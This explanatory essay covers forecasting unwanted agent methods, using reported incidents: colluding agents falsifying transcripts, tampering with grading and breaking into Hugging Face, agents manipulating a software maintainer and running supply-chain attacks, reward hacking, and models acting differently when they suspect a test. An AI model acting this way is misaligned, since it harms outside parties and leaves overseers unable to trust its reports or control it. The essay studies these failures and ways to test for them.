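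METR reports no forecast by OpenAI from before the run, but the arrangements show what the company was relying on. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it gave them access to a shared store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. Its instructions told them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. It also relied on the tasks being possible, although the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

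Agents had already gained administrator access to the package store in late June and were leaving messages for one another there. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, closed the route to administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the new store to ask other agents for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. Posting required only the permission to install packages, which every agent needed for its work.

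Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat one by replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying transcripts or tampering with the grading. An operator who had listed methods using the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to submit the flag and stop, and would have missed the methods that followed from their mistaken belief about the rule.

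The agents also divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot normally observe the scoring. Several therefore set up automatic reports to the others that would be sent once the scorer ran.

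The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day agents found a way to read files on the company's servers, and later to run their own code there. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined.

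### What the investigators could infer about motive

METR concluded that most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer, although the obvious explanation was that they wanted answers to their tasks. The evidence comes from the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An AI system labelled the reasons each agent gave, allowing more than one, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

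The first two figures barely distinguish the two explanations, so the conclusion depends mainly on which reason was labelled as the main one. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labelling also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. However, the agents could already generate flags and had little use for an answer key, which supports the investigators' conclusion.

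The evidence that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task is stronger, because many of them wrote this down. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The investigators could not say how this behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because both questions were outside the agreed scope. They could not query the research model, and they did not learn why so many agents stopped at once. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified records of commands. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more careful ones.

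Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed what she had got wrong before she saw the evidence. She already knew that agents had attacked Hugging Face and that more than one model was involved. She thought that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others. She also thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled, and she expected the motive to be stealing answer keys. She was surprised that the agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs and that they tried to falsify transcripts. Even knowing the outcome, an expert misjudged the scale, the means of communication and the purpose, which suggests that these would have been even harder to predict in June.

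### Ten runs in 122

Later that month, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a way through the defences. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them (8.2 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

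But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. One unusual run could make other unusual runs more likely, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

The test conditions also limit what can be predicted from the figure. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also went outside the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

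The rate depended heavily on the model, although a list of possible methods would have been the same for all of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, in 43 attempts (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other run, in 35 attempts (3 percent), and the remaining models accounted for none in 44 attempts.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Less than three weeks earlier, during the Hugging Face attack, one agent had proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another had vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). That veto did not reliably predict whether such agents would manipulate people as well as attack computers.

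### Why forecasters miss methods

The hardest omissions to correct are methods that nobody imagined. AISI says it did not anticipate agents using their internet access against real people. The row about persuading someone to accept a bad patch would have covered this, but that row is easy to write in hindsight. Tracing each step that leads to the score can reveal some of these methods in advance. It would not have revealed an agent ruining its own run to help others, because a list of ways to achieve a goal naturally leaves out actions that sacrifice it.

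Sometimes the forecaster thinks of a method but wrongly judges it to be beyond the system's ability. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An estimate of skill applies to the model tested, so the operator needs to make a new one for each successor.

A barrier can also give false confidence. OpenAI knew that agents had abused the package store, and it closed the route they had used to become administrators. But agents did not need administrator powers to leave messages, so the fix did not prevent that. In a smaller example that Rogero reports, the Qwen Team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, and its agents tried others. In both cases the operator blocked one way of carrying out a method but listed the whole method as blocked. It would have been safer to ask what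 else the agents could do with the access they still had.

Other methods arise only among many agents. An operator might correctly judge that no single agent has the time or skill to break into a company, then run thousands of agents at once. The agent that started the main message board in July passed its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, so the project could continue past the first agent's time limit. METR judges that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. For a large run, the operator has to fill in the table for the whole population and include every resource that more than one agent can reach.

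These categories overlap. AISI's incident, for instance, involved an unimagined target, an outdated estimate of ability and some cooperation between agents. Sorting a case into them also involves some guesswork, because operators seldom publish what they expected.

### Whether the kinds of method were foreseeable

Someone who had read the record up to early July 2026 could have predicted many of the kinds of methods that followed. Rogero describes a web research test in March in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key in 18 runs, succeeding in two. In June, evaluators reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model was trying to learn how the scoring worked, and a few weeks later it and another model attacked Hugging Face, apparently for the same reason.

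METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had also warned more generally that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. Rogero also observes that agents often escalate when easier ways of cheating are blocked. Since at least a third of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, a forecaster could reasonably have expected many agents to get stuck, investigate the scorer and try whatever shared systems they could reach.

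Hindsight makes this case look better than it is. The record contained many methods that the agents did not use, and nobody has shown that a forecaster working in June would have picked out the right ones. Broad categories are also easy to satisfy. "The agents will attack another system" would have been correct whether they broke into Hugging Face, a university or OpenAI itself. In a fair test, forecasters would write down their categories before a run, then count the methods used that fell outside them and the predicted categories that never occurred.

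How much the missing details matter depends on how the operator will use the forecast. An operator who expected the agents to steal answers might have guarded the answer keys more closely, which would have done nothing to protect the package store. But an operator who expected only that stuck agents would try to use outside systems would have had enough reason to cut off the internet and give each agent its own package store, without knowing that Hugging Face would be the target.

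## Estimating methods from test runs and past use

An operator with a list of possible methods can run the system many times and count how often each one occurs. The awkward result is a count of zero. If an agent has the same probability p of deleting customer data in every run, the probability that it deletes nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the largest value of p that remains compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

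(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3 in 1,000, so the agent could still delete data about 3,000 times in a million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

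The rule assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent deletes data. The operator then has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 14 percent. Runs are also not independent when agents can leave each other messages, as some did in AISI's 122-run test.

It also assumes that reviewers would notice every deletion. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000. And it assumes that p is the same in use as in the test, which more runs can't establish if the test tasks are easier, shorter or more obviously artificial than the real ones.

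### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it from past use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
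2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model label each response for every known kind, using fixed instructions. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team tracked 20 categories, 11 of which cover harmful content such as harassment. Most of the other nine concern how the model does a task, such as whether it invents a tool's output or claims to have finished work it has not done. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with a file attached, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

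The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April after improving the simulation. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with an existing OpenAI evaluation, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories and uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the existing evaluation in 7 of 13 (54 percent), which is close to chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing evaluation in 16.

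The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. This mainly shows that the simulation separated common behaviours from rare ones, since the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were half the true rate. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so even a rough idea of which behaviours were common would have produced some correlation.

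A harder comparison is with the forecast that nothing will change, which uses the previous model's rate. To compare the two, the team gave each forecast p a penalty based on the number of occurrences, K, in N real responses:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the actual count a lower probability. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the study gives no evidence that simulation beats the previous rate overall. The simulation was closer to the truth in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An operator doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so they can't pick the better forecast for each category.

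This average depends mostly on a few common behaviours. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 responses per 100,000, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation had forecast 198.2. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127.2 responses per 100,000, but the actual rate was 322.3, which was closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty.

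### The calculator-hacking forecast

The simulation's largest error, as a ratio, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking. A user could believe that the answer came from a source when the model had only done arithmetic. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

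Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team showed afterwards that its audit would have found this method before the model's release. The simulation could therefore reveal the method and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often a later model would use it.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new responses within its own real conversations. Because users' requests were the same in both sets of responses, any large difference between them had to come from the simulated environment. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including calculator hacking. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the responses with different software than real users get, which they have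 since fixed.

The result is a reason for caution about forecasts for any method that depends on a tool. A model can use a browser as a calculator only if the browser is available, and how often it does so may depend on how the browser responds. Harassment needs only text, so a poorly simulated browser should affect that forecast less. Still, the forecast for misstated tool results was nearly exact, which shows that some behaviour involving tools is predictable even in an imperfect simulation.

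A coding agent is harder to simulate because its method may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and other systems. Recreating all of these as they were may be impossible, and connecting an untested model to the live versions could cause the damage the operator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model to invent the tools' responses. They gave this model the record of the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

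The team tested the simulation on internal coding tasks at OpenAI by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation and asking which was real. That model mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time with none of the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The result shows that one model could not tell the two apart, but it does not show that the agent would choose the same methods in both. The record of the original run also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and an operator looking for new methods cares most about those runs.

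Outside operators have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An operator with a few months of records from its own coding agent might forecast better with those than with public data, because they come from the projects the next model will work on.

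### How common a new method must be before an audit finds it

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that someone has named in advance. An audit for unknown methods needs more data, because a reviewer may not recognise a new kind of behaviour from a single strange response. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed they would identify any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which they might miss.

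Under these assumptions, the audit had at least a 95 percent chance of finding every new kind that occurred in 2.86 or more responses per 100,000, or about 20 expected examples. It found no new kinds. For one named behaviour that the graders never miss, the same number of clean conversations would give a limit of about 0.43 per 100,000 by the rule of three. The audit's limit is between six and seven times as high, and it depends on the auditors recognising a pattern after ten examples. The main evidence that they would is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

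### Forecasting from the tail

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures by estimating the probability that each prompt produces a bad response. An ordinary test draws one response to each prompt and records whether it was bad. But two prompts that both produced safe responses may have very different chances of producing a bad one, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

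Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. When the bad response is one particular sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Otherwise they draw many responses to the same prompt and count the bad ones. They then extrapolate from the prompts with the highest probabilities, the tail of the distribution, to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

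They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψₙ, satisfies ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b. Solving for it and converting back to a probability gives

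ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then put in the number of prompts they expect in use.

The formula implies that −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the bad response, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives exponents of about 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly not have produced the bad response.

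Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

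The worst prompt is not the only source of risk. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad response across n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have an independent one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent, even though no single prompt is likely to. Forecasts of this combined chance were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

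One of their experiments is closer to method prediction. The team wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions in short scenarios. One action would gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy the model's weights elsewhere. The team used a small sample of the instructions to forecast the highest probability of choosing that action. The forecasts were wrong by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above one half. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it has a free choice.

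Applying the extrapolation method to a coding agent would take a lot of compute, because the operator would have to run each task many times. Many different sequences of commands count as tampering with the tests, so the total probability can't be read off the model's token probabilities. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on chat prompts, drawing 100 responses to each prompt, or 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced any bad responses. If a behaviour never occurs in the samples, there is no tail to extrapolate. Someone must also have named the behaviour. The method assumes that later prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model.

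### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make its behavior differ between the two. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

They first gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. They seemed to recognise the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. This shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests when asked, but it is not evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested while it worked.

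The other two measures used the chain of thought that GPT-5.2 wrote during the task. The model explicitly considered whether it was being tested for misconduct in 1.2 and 26.8 percent of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it in 62 and 76 percent of the test samples, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. Both measures miss cases where the model recognizes a test but does not write that down. For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

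A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a forecast only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In an earlier study, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The company warned that the trained model might also have become better at recognising tests, so the improvement in real use could be smaller. Barez and colleagues consider behavioural safety measures unreliable against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation so that it can pursue a different goal later.

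Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody will be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines how the Anthropic model that attacked a public software project during AISI's July tests came to believe that its target was simulated. Among other things, the model argued that a responsible organiser would never direct an agent at a stranger, so the project's maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It also treated the system clock's 2026 date as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Knowing that a model suspects a test therefore doesn't tell an operator whether it will behave better or worse in use, which depends on what the model infers from being tested.

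### Long tasks

The longer a task takes, the fewer runs an operator can afford. In AISI's Zero Energy test, an agent must take control of a simulated company network that has no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even if those attempts were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At $168 a run, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000, and running 1,000 such tasks 100 times each to forecast from the tail would cost about $17 million.

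Short tasks cost less to run, but they give an agent fewer opportunities to use an unwanted method. If an agent had a one in 10,000 chance at each step of starting to tamper with the tests, it would do so in about 0.5 percent of 50-step runs and 39 percent of 5,000-step runs. In practice the chance probably changes during a run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for help elsewhere after getting stuck on impossible tasks, and a test that ended sooner might have recorded only honest attempts. In Zero Energy, agents designed experiments and built their own tools to get past the defences, behaviour AISI had not seen in any of its earlier simulated networks.

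Testers can save time by starting an agent partway through a task. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (AISI, 2026) describes using such summaries to place a model deep in a simulated cyber task without running the earlier part. This also lets testers control what the model is told has happened so far. But they have to choose the situation to summarize, so the technique is better for checking a known danger than for finding where a long run might lead.

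### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

AISI used this test to see how often OpenAI's models would attack software outside the limits of a security exercise. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks in simulated runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 percent. An operator who predicted Astra's rate from Sol's would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four, and one who relied on GPT-5.5's rate would have predicted no attacks.

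The models' methods changed too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so their records contained no example of this step. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

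The 29.2 percent is not a forecast for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity. AISI regards the chance that Astra recognised the simulation as the main limitation of the results. It thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but the test can't establish how often.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one of these tests, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can become more careful in one kind of situation and more reckless in another. This is a reason to distrust any single rate of misbehaviour for a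 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Some rates are similar from one model to the next. The Decoder reports that on a set of cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, AISI found cheating in 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95 percent interval is roughly 11 to 18 percent, so the differences between models could be due to chance. As in the ChatGPT study, each model's rate would have predicted the next model's rate well.

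The rate of cheating in general may be steadier across models than the rate of supply-chain attacks, because cheating includes many methods, some of them easy. A model that lacks the skill to complete a difficult attack will have a rate of zero regardless of its inclinations, and the rate can jump when the next model acquires the skill. Even specialists find it hard to predict when that will happen. Engadget reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Sol failed every time, but both Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

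An operator can catch changes in known methods by repeating the old tests on each new model before using it. AISI drew on lessons from earlier incidents in its supply-chain test, and it thinks testers could use this approach on a much larger scale. The institute says it is an urgent and open technical question how to detect failures that no earlier model has shown.

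## Using the system's own account of its reasoning

Test runs show what a system did, but an operator also needs to know why it did so to predict what it will do on a different task. Most current models write what looks like an explanation, either while they work or when asked afterwards.

A model's chain of thought becomes input for what it writes next, so a sentence such as "the third test expects 42, so I could return 42 for that input" can affect the edit that follows. An explanation requested after the edit cannot have affected it, and the model can often produce a plausible reason whatever the real cause was.

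Researchers call a chain of thought or a later explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's behaviour. They can't check this directly because they don't understand that process. But they can measure the text's simulatability, which is how well it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. An observer may use a chain of thought to predict the next action in the same run, while there is still time to stop it, but uses a later explanation to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

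### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Suppose an observer sees how a model answered one question and must predict its answer to a slightly different one. Barez and colleagues proposed measuring the gain in simulatability, A₁ − A₀, where A₁ is the observer's accuracy with the model's explanation and A₀ is the accuracy without it. This gain is hard to compare across tasks, because an observer who is already right 95 percent of the time without the explanation can gain at most five percentage points.

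Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by measuring the share of errors that the explanation removes. The observer's error rate is 1 − A₀ without the explanation and 1 − A₁ with it, so that share is

[(1 − A₀) − (1 − A₁)] / (1 − A₀).

The two ones in the numerator cancel, which leaves the formula for Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

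If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.83, errors fall from 25 to 17 per 100 predictions, and NSG is 0.08/0.25, or 0.32. The same rise from 0.50 gives an NSG of 0.16. A value of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, and a negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

NSG is a net figure, so the eight extra correct predictions could come from twelve that the explanation corrected and four that it made wrong. NSG also becomes unstable when A₀ is close to 1. If a coding agent repairs the code in 98 percent of runs, an observer who always predicts a repair already scores 0.98, and one more correct prediction in 100 raises NSG by 0.5. An operator worried about the other 2 percent of runs should measure accuracy on them separately.

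### Explanations of ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most questions came from standard datasets about people and asked, for example, whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave. The model gave one of two answers and explained it. The team then picked another real case that differed in at most two features, and five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, with and without the explanation. Seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of cases each.

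Explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. Explanations could not have removed every error, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The team estimated that this randomness limits NSG to about 78 percent for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its measured NSG was 36 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall from 100 percent.

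The gain also depended on the subject. Averaged across models, NSG was 43 percent for diabetes and 6 percent for a set of moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, and its explanation was that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it swerved and hit the men, contrary to that principle.

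An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. An operator could make the same mistake with a coding agent that leaves the tests unchanged and explains that it never changes files without permission. The explanation sounds like a rule covering every file, but the agent's behaviour with the tests doesn't show that it follows the rule for other files.

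Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, and the rate was highest in very small models and about 7 percent in frontier models. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. The models apparently had trouble describing how they weighed the facts that mattered most to the task, and concealment doesn't seem to be the main cause.

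Much of the benefit remained when the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 30 to 36 percent. The team takes this drop as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasoning. But most of what the observers learned was how a capable model might reason about such a case, which an operator could also learn by asking a second model.

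### Explanations of surprising behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They built an automated pipeline that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out responses that look odd. An AI investigator then edits each prompt in several ways to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

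An observer reads the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit to it would change the behaviour, then estimates whether the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. The team asked two models, one about 50 times the size of the other, to explain their own odd behaviour, and gave the explanations to five observers of varying ability. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions.

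Next the team trained both models to explain themselves, using more than 20,000 completed investigations for each. The trained models named specific causes and the edits that would confirm them. These explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, and the explanations' confident but often wrong claims misled them. An operator therefore shouldn't treat detail in an explanation as a sign of accuracy.

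In a narrower test, Karvonen and colleagues described an edit to models and asked them, yes or no, whether it would change their behaviour. On questions that came with a hint about the answer, the untrained small model nearly always said that removing the hint would change its answer, and the untrained large model nearly always said that it wouldn't, so their replies gave little information. After training on roughly 40,000 checked claims, both models did about as well on new investigations as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. The researchers also trained two small models on claims about each other. Each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself, so the study found no sign of private self-knowledge.

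Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. A patient record has a short, fixed list of features, so an explanation that mentions the important ones also applies to the next patient. An open-ended conversation has countless features, and the explanation may never mention the one that matters, such as the name of a variable. The studies also selected their cases differently. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary decisions, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour.

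For a routine choice, such as how an agent ranks bug reports by urgency, the first study is probably the better guide. The second better fits an operator who has just seen an agent do something bizarre and wants to know where else it might happen. Both studies tested single responses, so neither shows how well an agent can explain a run of several hundred steps.

### People and stronger observers

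Operators are people, who may use explanations differently from language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both as predictors. The yes-or-no questions required some general knowledge. For example, one might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a follow-up might ask about a sports car. Human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to seven follow-ups for each of 50 questions. They saw its answer to the original question without an explanation in one phase and with one in another, and their predictions were more accurate with the explanation.

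The language-model observers also improved, a weaker one by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. The stronger observer gained less because it predicted better without help. This fits the August result, in which explanations could help the best observers least and bad ones could hurt them most. The observers improved about as much from reading the chain of thought as from reading an explanation written afterwards.

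In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), three small models answered questions about a passage, and an observer predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Showing the observer the chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations given after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.

Some of that advantage came from information about the passage rather than the model. Reasoning by Meta's Llama model improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. A coding agent's chain of thought could help in the same way. If it includes the facts that the tests are writable and that the bug is in a library the agent can't change, those facts help an observer predict what any agent in that position might do next.

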